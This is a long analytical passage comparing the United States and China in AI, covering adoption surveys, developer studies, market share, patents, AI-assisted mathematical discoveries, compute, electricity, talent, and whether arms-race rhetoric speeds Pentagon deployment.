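Surveys of use should give earlier evidence than productivity statistics. CSIS compares three that cover both countries:

| Survey | Who uses AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations (generative AI only) | 65% | 83% |
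| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age | 26.3% | 15.4% |

China is ahead in the first survey, level in the second and behind in the third. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the order doesn't show that China lost a lead. Microsoft found a lower percentage of users in China than in America, but CSIS calculates that this still means about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. The percentage is the better guide to how far AI has changed the economy, while the number of users matters more to a company that wants customers or data.

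Surveys of a single country can disagree just as much. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that the survey of executives put the figure at about 70% for its four countries at roughly the same time.

Company size probably explains part of the difference. Imagine an economy of 90 small companies, of which 15% use AI, and ten large ones, of which 70% do. About 20% of all companies then use AI. But if the large companies employ 60% of the workers, about 48% of workers are at companies that use it. Both percentages are correct, so a comparison with China is useful only if the survey teams in both countries ask the same questions and weight companies in the same way.

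Such surveys also count a company where one manager occasionally uses a chatbot the same as a company that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. Hours of use, or the share of tasks that people do with AI, would better measure what Ding's theory is about.

### China's AI Plus plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for diffusion in its AI Plus plan of August 2025. Use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices is meant to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear what these are percentages of, and phones with AI assistants are much easier to count than factories that have reorganised to use AI.

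Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Like Froman, Chan thinks Beijing cares more about such uses than about artificial general intelligence. Chinese supporters present this as the more sensible path. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of superhuman AI to a quest for divine enlightenment, and contrasts it with China's specialised systems that bring tangible returns. An essay in American Affairs argues that Americans should take seriously the possibility that Beijing is right about where the benefits will arise.

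Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a China specialist, has cited Beijing's plans as evidence that China is far ahead in using AI. But plans show what a government wants, and the results so far are mixed. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, newspapers reported that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rapidly adopting its models. The *Foreign Affairs* article says that analysts later found this adoption shallow and slow. Many organisations had bought stand-alone machines with a model installed but had not connected them to their other software, though officials could still count these machines towards adoption targets.

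According to the article, central planning can also hold diffusion back. One of the plan's priorities, for example, is "global cooperation", and local officials who follow the plan closely may take money from hospitals, where AI has clearer uses. The Korea Times reported that in October 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, urged the public to have more confidence in China's AI after people claimed online that the country was failing to use it productively. The American government has no comparable targets, so its record is harder to judge against its own aims, but its officials also have less reason to inflate the numbers.

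### What companies build

In August 2026 RAND published a study of 1,181 companies that develop AI, 743 of them American and 438 Chinese. HK01's *美國蘭德智庫細查逾1000家中美AI公司 發現中美AI的「真正差異」* describes its design and findings. RAND's four researchers did not question the companies, although some accounts call the study a survey. They collected 26,629 candidates that had hired machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared in model rankings. A language model then removed any that were not for-profit, had headquarters outside the two countries or only used other companies' models. A company was also removed if the model's reasons for keeping it included a word like "probably". Software agents ran about 30 searches on each remaining company and classified it in nine ways.

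The two countries' companies differ most in what they apply AI to:

| Share of AI developers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% | 14% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Energy | 6% | 12% |
| Health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
| Cybersecurity | 7% | 3% |

Only about a tenth of AI developers in either China or the United States made money by selling access to a model, the business that most rankings cover. In China, 56.6% of the developers belonged to a larger company whose main business was something else, such as making cars, supplying power or running a telephone network, compared with 28.8% in the United States.

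HK01 suggests that companies in each country apply AI where it saves the most, such as on doctors' time in the United States and on production lines in China. This seems more plausible than the idea that Beijing's plans determine what companies build. The study found that Chinese developers were no more likely than American ones to pursue alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, even though the Chinese government has promoted such alternatives.

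That last finding is weak, however, because the researchers could not identify the model design of 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones. They recorded nearly equal shares as using transformers, 28% of the American companies and 27% of the Chinese ones. If these are shares of all companies, as they appear to be, then among companies with a known design, about 64% of the American ones and 84% of the Chinese ones use transformers.

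The study relied mainly on English-language sources, and Chinese state companies disclose little about their internal AI work, so it probably missed many Chinese developers. The researchers checked only 25 companies by hand, so the true error rate could have been as high as about 11% even if all 25 had been correct. The study also gives a start-up the same weight as Alibaba and covers companies that make AI, not those that use it. It provides good evidence about the kinds of work AI developers do in each country, but its totals of 743 and 438 don't reliably show which country is ahead.

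Robot counts support the finding that Chinese AI is more closely tied to manufacturing. In 2024 China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots. It had 2,027,200 in operation, according to CSIS, about five times the 393,700 in the United States. It also installed nearly nine times as many as the United States that year, so the gap is growing. The gap per worker is smaller because China has many more factory workers. Robot counts also don't measure who leads in the software that runs the robots. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in AI models for robots, but may struggle to manufacture on China's scale.

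Cheap models and large factories may reinforce each other. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that free Chinese models make it cheaper to use AI in factories, logistics and robots, and that this use generates real-world data. If that is right, China could gain from AI in ways that benchmarks do not measure. Governments could test this by comparing costs and output in similar factories with and without AI, but public data are scarce.

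### Market share as a test of winning

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that global market share was the best test of who was winning. An advantage of this test is that it depends on the choices of customers, who have little reason to make either government look good. It also counts every American chip or model sold abroad as a gain, even if the buyer is a rival, so people who accept the test will tend to prefer exports to export controls.

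China's share of the AI market depends on what one counts. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, RAND, 2026) uses visits to the websites of American and Chinese language models in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13%, HK01 reports. Price probably explains little of this rise, because most people use free versions. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that China's AI diplomacy sways ordinary users. Website visits leave out phone apps and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which is how many businesses use Chinese models.

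OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In late 2024 American models had 85% to 90% of the traffic among the most popular models, and Chinese models had almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were level. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily compare prices and switch, so they are more likely than most to choose a cheap model. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's data does not include that traffic.

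Downloads favour China even more. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers have built more new models from Chinese ones. But a program that downloads the same model every night adds 365 to the count each year, while a company that serves a million customers from a single download adds one. The count also leaves out the best American models, which can't be downloaded.

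Revenue gives the opposite result. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Prices explain part of this gap. If developers use equal numbers of American tokens at $6 per million and Chinese tokens at $1.50 per million, American companies receive 80% of the money. Alibaba also earns nothing when someone downloads its Qwen model and runs it elsewhere. But revenue understates what Chinese companies gain from AI, because a carmaker that develops its own driving software records the income as car sales. The RAND study found that 16% of Chinese developers and 10% of American ones made AI only for their own use.

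Some analysts expect popular AI models to bring China influence even without revenue. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as a bet that supplying much of the developing world will bring data, influence over technical standards and political leverage. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) also treats open models as a source of influence and recommends that the United States support its own. According to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency. If they value agency, meaning control over what they build, they have reason to avoid depending on either country.

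The popularity of a downloadable model overstates how much its users depend on the developer. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, but Alibaba cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computers, and Airbnb could probably replace it with another model fairly quickly. A ministry that keeps its records and runs its AI on Huawei's cloud is more dependent, because Huawei could raise the price or end the service. To measure dependence, a government would need to estimate how long each important user would take to change suppliers and how much the change would cost.

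## What do research output, talent and computing power show?

Productivity statistics reveal a technology's effects years late. Research comes earlier, so papers, patents and the movements of scientists may show sooner where a country is heading. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, compares the United States and China on several measures:

| Measure | United States | China |
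|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of later citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

There is some truth to the usual interpretation that China produces more research and the United States produces better research, but several of the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look.

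### Patents, papers and notable models

China received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024 and the United States about 16,000. China has about four times as many people, so it received only about 1.5 times as many patents per person.

Subsidies probably account for some of China's patent total. For years, local governments in China paid companies and universities for patents, and officials had targets to meet. If a patent costs 5,000 yuan to obtain and the city pays 8,000, a company makes 3,000 yuan on a worthless patent, or 9,000 if it splits one small invention into three. China's patent office told local governments in 2021 to phase out these payments by 2025, so the 2024 figures may still include patents that companies sought for the money. Targets for papers have a similar effect, including in Western universities. A university that promotes staff by the number of papers they publish will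 get more papers, many of them short or repetitive.

Citations are supposed to correct for this, because inventors have less reason to cite a useless patent. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones. But comparing America's 12% of patents with its 52% of citations is misleading, because the patent figure covers one year and the citation figure covers fifteen. The American share of new AI patents was still 42.8% in 2015, and patents from that period have had much longer to collect citations.

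Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, and American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know of, which adds to the American total. But citations between the two countries favor China. According to Stanford HAI, American filings cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. A fairer test would compare patents granted in the same year and count only citations from third countries, such as Japan or Germany.

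China leads in both the number of papers and total citations. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China, so the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. This figure is rough because the database lists no country for 39% of the papers and covers only papers in English.

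The American lead over China in the 100 most-cited AI papers has shrunk quickly, from 64 papers against 33 in 2021 to 46 against 41 in 2024. It may have disappeared if China's total includes Hong Kong, which the AI Index counts separately. Hong Kong had 15 papers on the 2024 list, but some may already be among China's 41, because a paper with authors in both places counts once for each. If at least six of the 15 had no author from mainland China, the combined total was higher than the American one.

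The list also misses much of the research behind the best American models. Companies produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, but they accounted for only six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. American developers have become more secretive about their methods, and research they don't publish can't be cited. China's gains in the rankings may therefore partly reflect American companies publishing less.

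Counts of notable models come closer to what governments care about, but they depend on the judgment of Epoch AI's staff, who choose the models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. The staff also keep adding models from earlier years. The chapter's online summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones for 2025, almost the same ratio as 50 to 30.

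These additions can create false trends. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before. According to the AI Index, however, the number of new notable models fell in every major region in 2025. The Next Web probably took the figure of 15 from the index's previous edition, before Epoch AI had added more models from 2024.

The count also gives more weight to companies that release many models. OpenAI accounted for 19 models, more than a third of the American total, while Anthropic, whose models often led the rankings, had far fewer.

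Counts of papers on responsible AI, which includes safety, bias and interpretability, can be unstable. *China closes the AI model gap*, from the news site CIW, reports that Chinese researchers had 812 such papers accepted at selected conferences in 2025, up from 322 in 2024, while the American number fell from 788 to 394. It calls this a structural shift in Chinese research. A real increase in China is plausible, but American work on the subject is unlikely to have halved in a year. Changes in which papers the conferences accepted, or in how the compilers classified them, could explain part of the drop.

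### Discoveries made with AI

Papers about AI show how much effort a country puts into studying the technology. Governments can also measure a result by counting the discoveries that scientists make with AI.

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to do this. Mathematicians named the important open problems long before anyone could use AI on them, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An open problem is also an excellent held-out test, because no developer can train a model on an answer that nobody knows.

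djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The wave includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI as well as ones that AI systems solved alone.

The most famous results came from American systems. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Kommersant columnist Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that a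 Google system, Cogentic, found a faster proven method of splitting large numbers into prime factors.

OpenAI has produced the most results. In October it announced solutions to 372 long-standing maths problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Its agents had attempted 4,000, so they solved about 9%. OpenAI has not said which problems they failed to solve, so nobody can tell whether another country's system would have done better on the same set.

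China has at least one comparable result. Global Times' *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem* reports that a team led by Xu Disheng proved the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a problem about chaotic systems that had been open since the 1990s. The team used Intern-S2, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The mathematicians chose the research direction, while the model searched the literature and tested possible arguments. Two groups at Peking University then verified the proof by computer. According to the newspaper, this was the first time Chinese researchers had solved a major conjecture with a Chinese model.

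Some discoveries are hard to assign to one country. A neurosurgeon in Beijing proved Crouzeix's conjecture, a 2004 conjecture about matrices, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had worked on it for 16 hours, according to Newsbomb's *Αυτό το μαθηματικό πρόβλημα δεκαετιών λύθηκε από Κινέζο γιατρό*. The surgeon had started from a question about brain ultrasound. The result counts for the United States in a comparison of AI systems, but for China in a comparison of how well each country's scientists use them.

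Shing-Tung Yau, a Chinese mathematician who won the Fields Medal, said in October that China was falling behind the United States in applying AI to frontier science, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He was speaking at the launch of an alliance of eight Chinese institutions for AI in mathematics, so he had a reason to stress the need for the alliance, but the results so far support his claim.

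In November, researchers from Moonshot, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute published an exam of 100 research problems in theoretical computer science, with answers that a computer can check. 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026) reports that leading models produced some new constructions, but none could solve an open conjecture alone. These findings seem to contradict the American results, most likely because the researchers could test only models available to outsiders. OpenAI's 372 results came from an unreleased model, and Alpöge worked with internal versions of Claude. If this explanation is right, mathematical discoveries give foreign governments rare evidence of what American laboratories' unreleased models can do.

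Discoveries in mathematics are good evidence of capability but weak evidence of national advantage, because once a proof is public, mathematicians in Beijing can use it as freely as those in California. Mathematical skill may also not carry over to other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle with everyday planning.

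Discoveries in chemistry or medicine could be worth more to an economy, but they are harder to verify. The Shanghai AI Laboratory says its platform helped a group at Wuhan University cut a development cycle in electrochemistry from 5–10 years to 1–2. Nobody can check this claim by running a program, because it depends on how long the work would have taken without AI.

A government that set targets for solved problems might also repeat the mistake it made with patents. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

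### Compute

No government publishes a reliable total of its country's compute, so researchers estimate it from sales. They divide a chip designer's revenue from AI chips by the average price to get the number sold. A modest error in the price can change the result by a fifth. If a company earns $30 billion from AI chips, it has sold a million at an average price of $30,000, but 1.2 million at $25,000. Researchers then convert different chips into a common unit, usually the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2023.

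Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of it. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest, and Huawei had a small but growing share.

These figures show who designed the chips, not which country uses them. A national total also requires an estimate of where the chips went and a rule for counting chips that a company in one country rents in another. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the compute is Malaysian by location, Chinese by use and perhaps American by ownership.

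Counting data centres is no substitute for measuring computing power. The count that puts the United States far ahead shows only 449 in China, fewer than in Germany or Britain, although China almost certainly has far more compute than either.

RAND's 2025 commentary on compute gives two different ratios of American to Chinese compute. The ratio is roughly ten in the text but about six in the chart, where the United States had 77% of the world's total and China had 12%. Both ratios show a large American lead, but a forecast of how many AI systems each economy could run would differ by more than half depending on which ratio it used.

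The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines since 2018 and to leading AI chips since 2022. RAND describes several ways in which Chinese companies nevertheless obtained compute:

- **Modified chips.** The 2022 rules contained technical errors, so Nvidia could sell China slightly altered versions of its restricted chips. DeepSeek used some of them.
- **Chips made in Taiwan.** TSMC produced about three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for a company that was secretly acting for Huawei. Together they were worth about a million H100s.
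- **Stockpiles.** News of restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked months before they took effect in December 2024. Chinese companies bought enough for several years.
- **Smuggling.** The highest estimates at the time were typically in the tens of thousands of chips.

The Taiwanese dies mattered most. A million H100 equivalents is about 6% of the world's total at the end of 2025, while 50,000 smuggled H100s would be 0.3%. The dies also make Huawei look like a stronger manufacturer than it is, since TSMC made the silicon for many of its best chips. RAND estimated that those chips were about four years behind the best American ones, and that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of them to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Connecting three times as many chips is also harder, and Huawei's software for doing so was less mature than Nvidia's.

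Rented chips are harder to track than smuggled ones because they never enter China. The original controls covered only the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The United States tightened its rules on such rentals in late 2026, and it is too early to see the effect in Chinese AI models. It has also loosened some controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. RAND's ratio predates both changes, so officials should not treat it as current.

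It is also unclear how much of the gap the controls caused. Chinese researchers found that big American technology companies were spending about eight times as much as Chinese ones on capital investment in 2026. Spending at that ratio would produce a compute gap of roughly the size RAND describes even if every company could buy the same chips. But some Chinese companies presumably spend less because they can't buy the chips they want. To measure the effect of the controls, analysts would need to know what those companies would have bought without them.

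### Electricity

China's advantage in electricity is at least as large as America's in chips. China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added about 54. The Next Web reports that China's reserve margin, the capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, so its total capacity is about twice what it needs.

Most of this capacity is irrelevant to AI for now. The world's AI data centres could draw about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. If China had 12% of the world's compute, as in RAND's chart, it would have needed about 3.6 gigawatts at that rate. Even if its older chips used three times as much power for the same work, it would have needed only about 11 gigawatts, or 2% of the capacity it added in a single year.

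Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. Even if the new plants ran at a fifth of capacity, China's AI would need only about a tenth of their output.

Cheap power also saves little money compared with the price of a chip. An H100 running all year at 1.7 kilowatts uses about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,200 at 8 cents each. The chip costs around $30,000. Halving the price of electricity would save about $600 a year, which does little for a company that can't get the chip.

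Electricity matters more as a limit on the United States. The country added 54 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, nearly twice what all the world's AI data centres could draw, so it has no simple national shortage. But a data centre needs power at a particular place, day and night, and American grids have suffered from decades of underinvestment. Chips waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection add nothing to usable compute, although they are still included in estimates based on sales. China's spare power would become a much bigger advantage if Huawei learned to make good chips in large numbers, or if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell such chips freely to China.

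### Talent

China has trained many of the researchers who work in American laboratories, so the American lead depends partly on whether they stay. A study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, a loss of only about 2% a year.

Other figures are worse for the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. But the accompanying chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), so the fall could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures, or both. On a twelve-month average, net flow fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025 but remained positive.

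The two findings are compatible. The Carnegie study followed people who had already settled in the United States by 2019, many of whom now have families and senior jobs there. It can't show what a student graduating in Beijing in 2026 will do. If more of these students stay in China, American laboratories will keep their current staff for years while the supply of new researchers shrinks. A government that tracked only researchers who had already moved would be late to notice the decline.

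Neither source measures which country has more talent. The AI Index counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in second-placed India, but its data supplier covers only people outside China, so the ranking is not evidence that the United States is ahead of China. Even with China included, a head count would be a crude measure, because a few hundred people at a handful of companies build most frontier models.

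### Does compute predict who will lead?

RAND argued in 2025 that total compute was a better predictor of who would lead in AI than benchmark scores. Results since then support part of that argument.

RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but by Epoch AI's measure they stayed at least four months behind. RAND's mistake supports its broader case. A forecast based on Arena's ratings in February 2025, when the best models were almost tied, would have been that the two countries would stay roughly level, while a forecast based on compute would have been that the United States would pull ahead again. By March 2026 the gap had widened, and American companies released another group of much stronger models that autumn.

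Compute is a poor guide to the size of the American lead, however. The world's total compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If American compute grew at the same rate, the United States passed China's current total about 19 months ago, assuming it now has six times as much compute as China, or 23 months ago, assuming it has ten times as much. But most estimates of China's capability lag in 2026 are between four and eight months.

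RAND pointed out that a country can concentrate its chips on a single project, so a sixfold advantage in total compute need not produce a sixfold advantage in any one model. Suppose the United States has 77 units of compute, divided equally among five companies, and each company uses a fifth of its share to train its best model. Each model gets about three units. If China has 12 units and puts half of them into one project, that project gets six. China has not pooled its chips in this way, but published research and distillation may also narrow the gap between the two countries' models.

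The mathematical results also suggest that the shortage affects some activities much more than others. OpenAI's average solution used only about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with its public models. Chinese laboratories easily have enough chips for such a search, so if they are behind, it is probably because they lack a model as good as OpenAI's unreleased one. A shortage of compute may still explain why they lack one, since developers need a great deal of it to train a model and to run the experiments that precede training.

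RAND's prediction about deployment has been less accurate. RAND expected the chip shortage to limit China's ability to supply AI to other countries, but by April 2026 Chinese models had caught up with American ones in traffic on OpenRouter. RAND underestimated the importance of open-weight models, which foreign customers can run on their own chips. When an American cloud company runs Kimi K3 for its clients, it uses American compute to increase a Chinese developer's market share.

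RAND also compared AI systems to employees and argued that with ten times the compute, the United States could run ten times as many systems. But most companies in the surveys say AI has not affected their productivity so far, which suggests that something other than the supply of compute limits the gains.

This is a weak test because it covers only two leading countries and less than two years of results. Compute predicted which country would have the best models better than early 2025 scores did. But American companies also had more money and, probably, more experienced researchers, and any of these three advantages could explain the outcome. A better test would be to record both countries' compute now and see whether the capability lag grows over the next two years as the rental rules take effect.

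## Does talk of an arms race speed up deployment?

Critics often say that arms-race framing pushes AI into use before it is ready. That is true only if leaders describe AI as a race, the description changes their decisions, and those decisions bring AI into use sooner. There is plenty of evidence that leaders talk this way. It is harder to show that the talk changes their decisions, because officials and companies often wanted the same decisions for other reasons. The evidence that those decisions speed up deployment is mixed, even at the Pentagon, where the orders were most explicit.

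### Who talks of a race

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. In January 2025 Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. A few months later the Republican senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such statements. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in 2024, advising Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

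Companies used the same argument when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited China in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly.

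Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has studied who promotes the arms-race framing. In 2025 he concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The Transformer article draws on a later paper by its writer, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They trace the story to 2017, when China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

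Transformer has its own interests here. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded RAND and CSET, two of the organisations that the article describes as shaping Biden's China policy.

People have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials and Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited it to support strict controls on chip exports, while Nvidia and David Sacks cited it to support selling more chips abroad. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. One of them, the head of DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Speakers in the same debate can thus describe China both as a rival with no rules and as an example of overregulation. Many of them probably cite the race to support policies they already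 wanted.

A self-serving argument can still be correct, as the Army's and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles were during the missile gap. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises the American strategy but accepts that the competition is real. Chinese leaders talk about it too. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in People's Daily. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts much more against the claim that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence than against the claim that the two countries are rivals in AI.

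### Does the talk change decisions?

Officials sometimes cite competition with China to justify decisions they have already made. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. A week later his AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But R1 can't have prompted the revocation, which the Republican Party had promised in its platform the previous summer. Belief in a rivalry with China may still have contributed to that promise.

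Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the argument failed. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 after these warnings, but that is weak evidence that they worked, because the ban was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost, but the appeal to China had not won them a majority.

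California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier models. Lobbying about China may have influenced him, but his stated reasons do not show that it did.

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of arms-race talk on voters. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents that China is close behind, then ask everyone whether they support a safety rule. They would need about 1,600 people in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%. Even a clear result would not show how ministers or senators decide, since they hear the argument repeatedly and from people with money to spend.

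The best evidence that the framing affects decisions is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth sent to Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026. It sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend.

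Hegseth accordingly listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He made fast delivery of new models a main criterion for buying them, and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not impose their own limits. He also ordered funding reviews for exercises that made no meaningful use of AI.

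In the memorandum, Hegseth gives the race as the reason for speed, which makes it stronger evidence than any of the speeches. But Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that it was the Pentagon's third strategy for accelerating AI in four years, so the department had wanted speed before Hegseth wrote it. He also never named China, and he attributed the pace of the race to innovation by American companies.

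Trump's follow-up order in June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't name China either. It tells agencies to buy new models faster to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. An official could want to close that gap even if no rival had AI.

### What changed at the Pentagon

Some adoption sped up. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The change followed a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. A wish not to depend on one supplier explains the expansion at least as well as fear of China does.

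American commanders also used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. This was large-scale deployment, but the army was already using Maven in 2024, so the operation does not show what the memorandum achieved.

In other respects the Pentagon fell well short of Hegseth's orders. He had asked for first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months. The department missed the deadline, and by mid-August it had said nothing about the projects' status. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, but it can take 12 to 18 months to certify that a system is secure enough for a government network. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported a certification in under six months. A new version of a model on an approved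 system may not need the full process, so the 30-day target and the certification times are not strictly comparable.

Kane and Chaudhry's explanation is that a board can waive rules but can't supply engineers, computers or usable data. A new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. They add that soldiers avoid software they don't trust, so cutting tests could slow adoption. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how often soldiers refuse to use AI. Chaudhry also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

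The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the cuts reduced the office's ability to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route. The office's staff feared that the armed services would use that route to avoid tests.

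But these cuts came more than seven months before the AI memorandum, and they affect weapons of every kind. Hegseth ordered the cuts to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. They make it easier to field AI without independent checks, but talk of an AI race is not an obvious cause of them.

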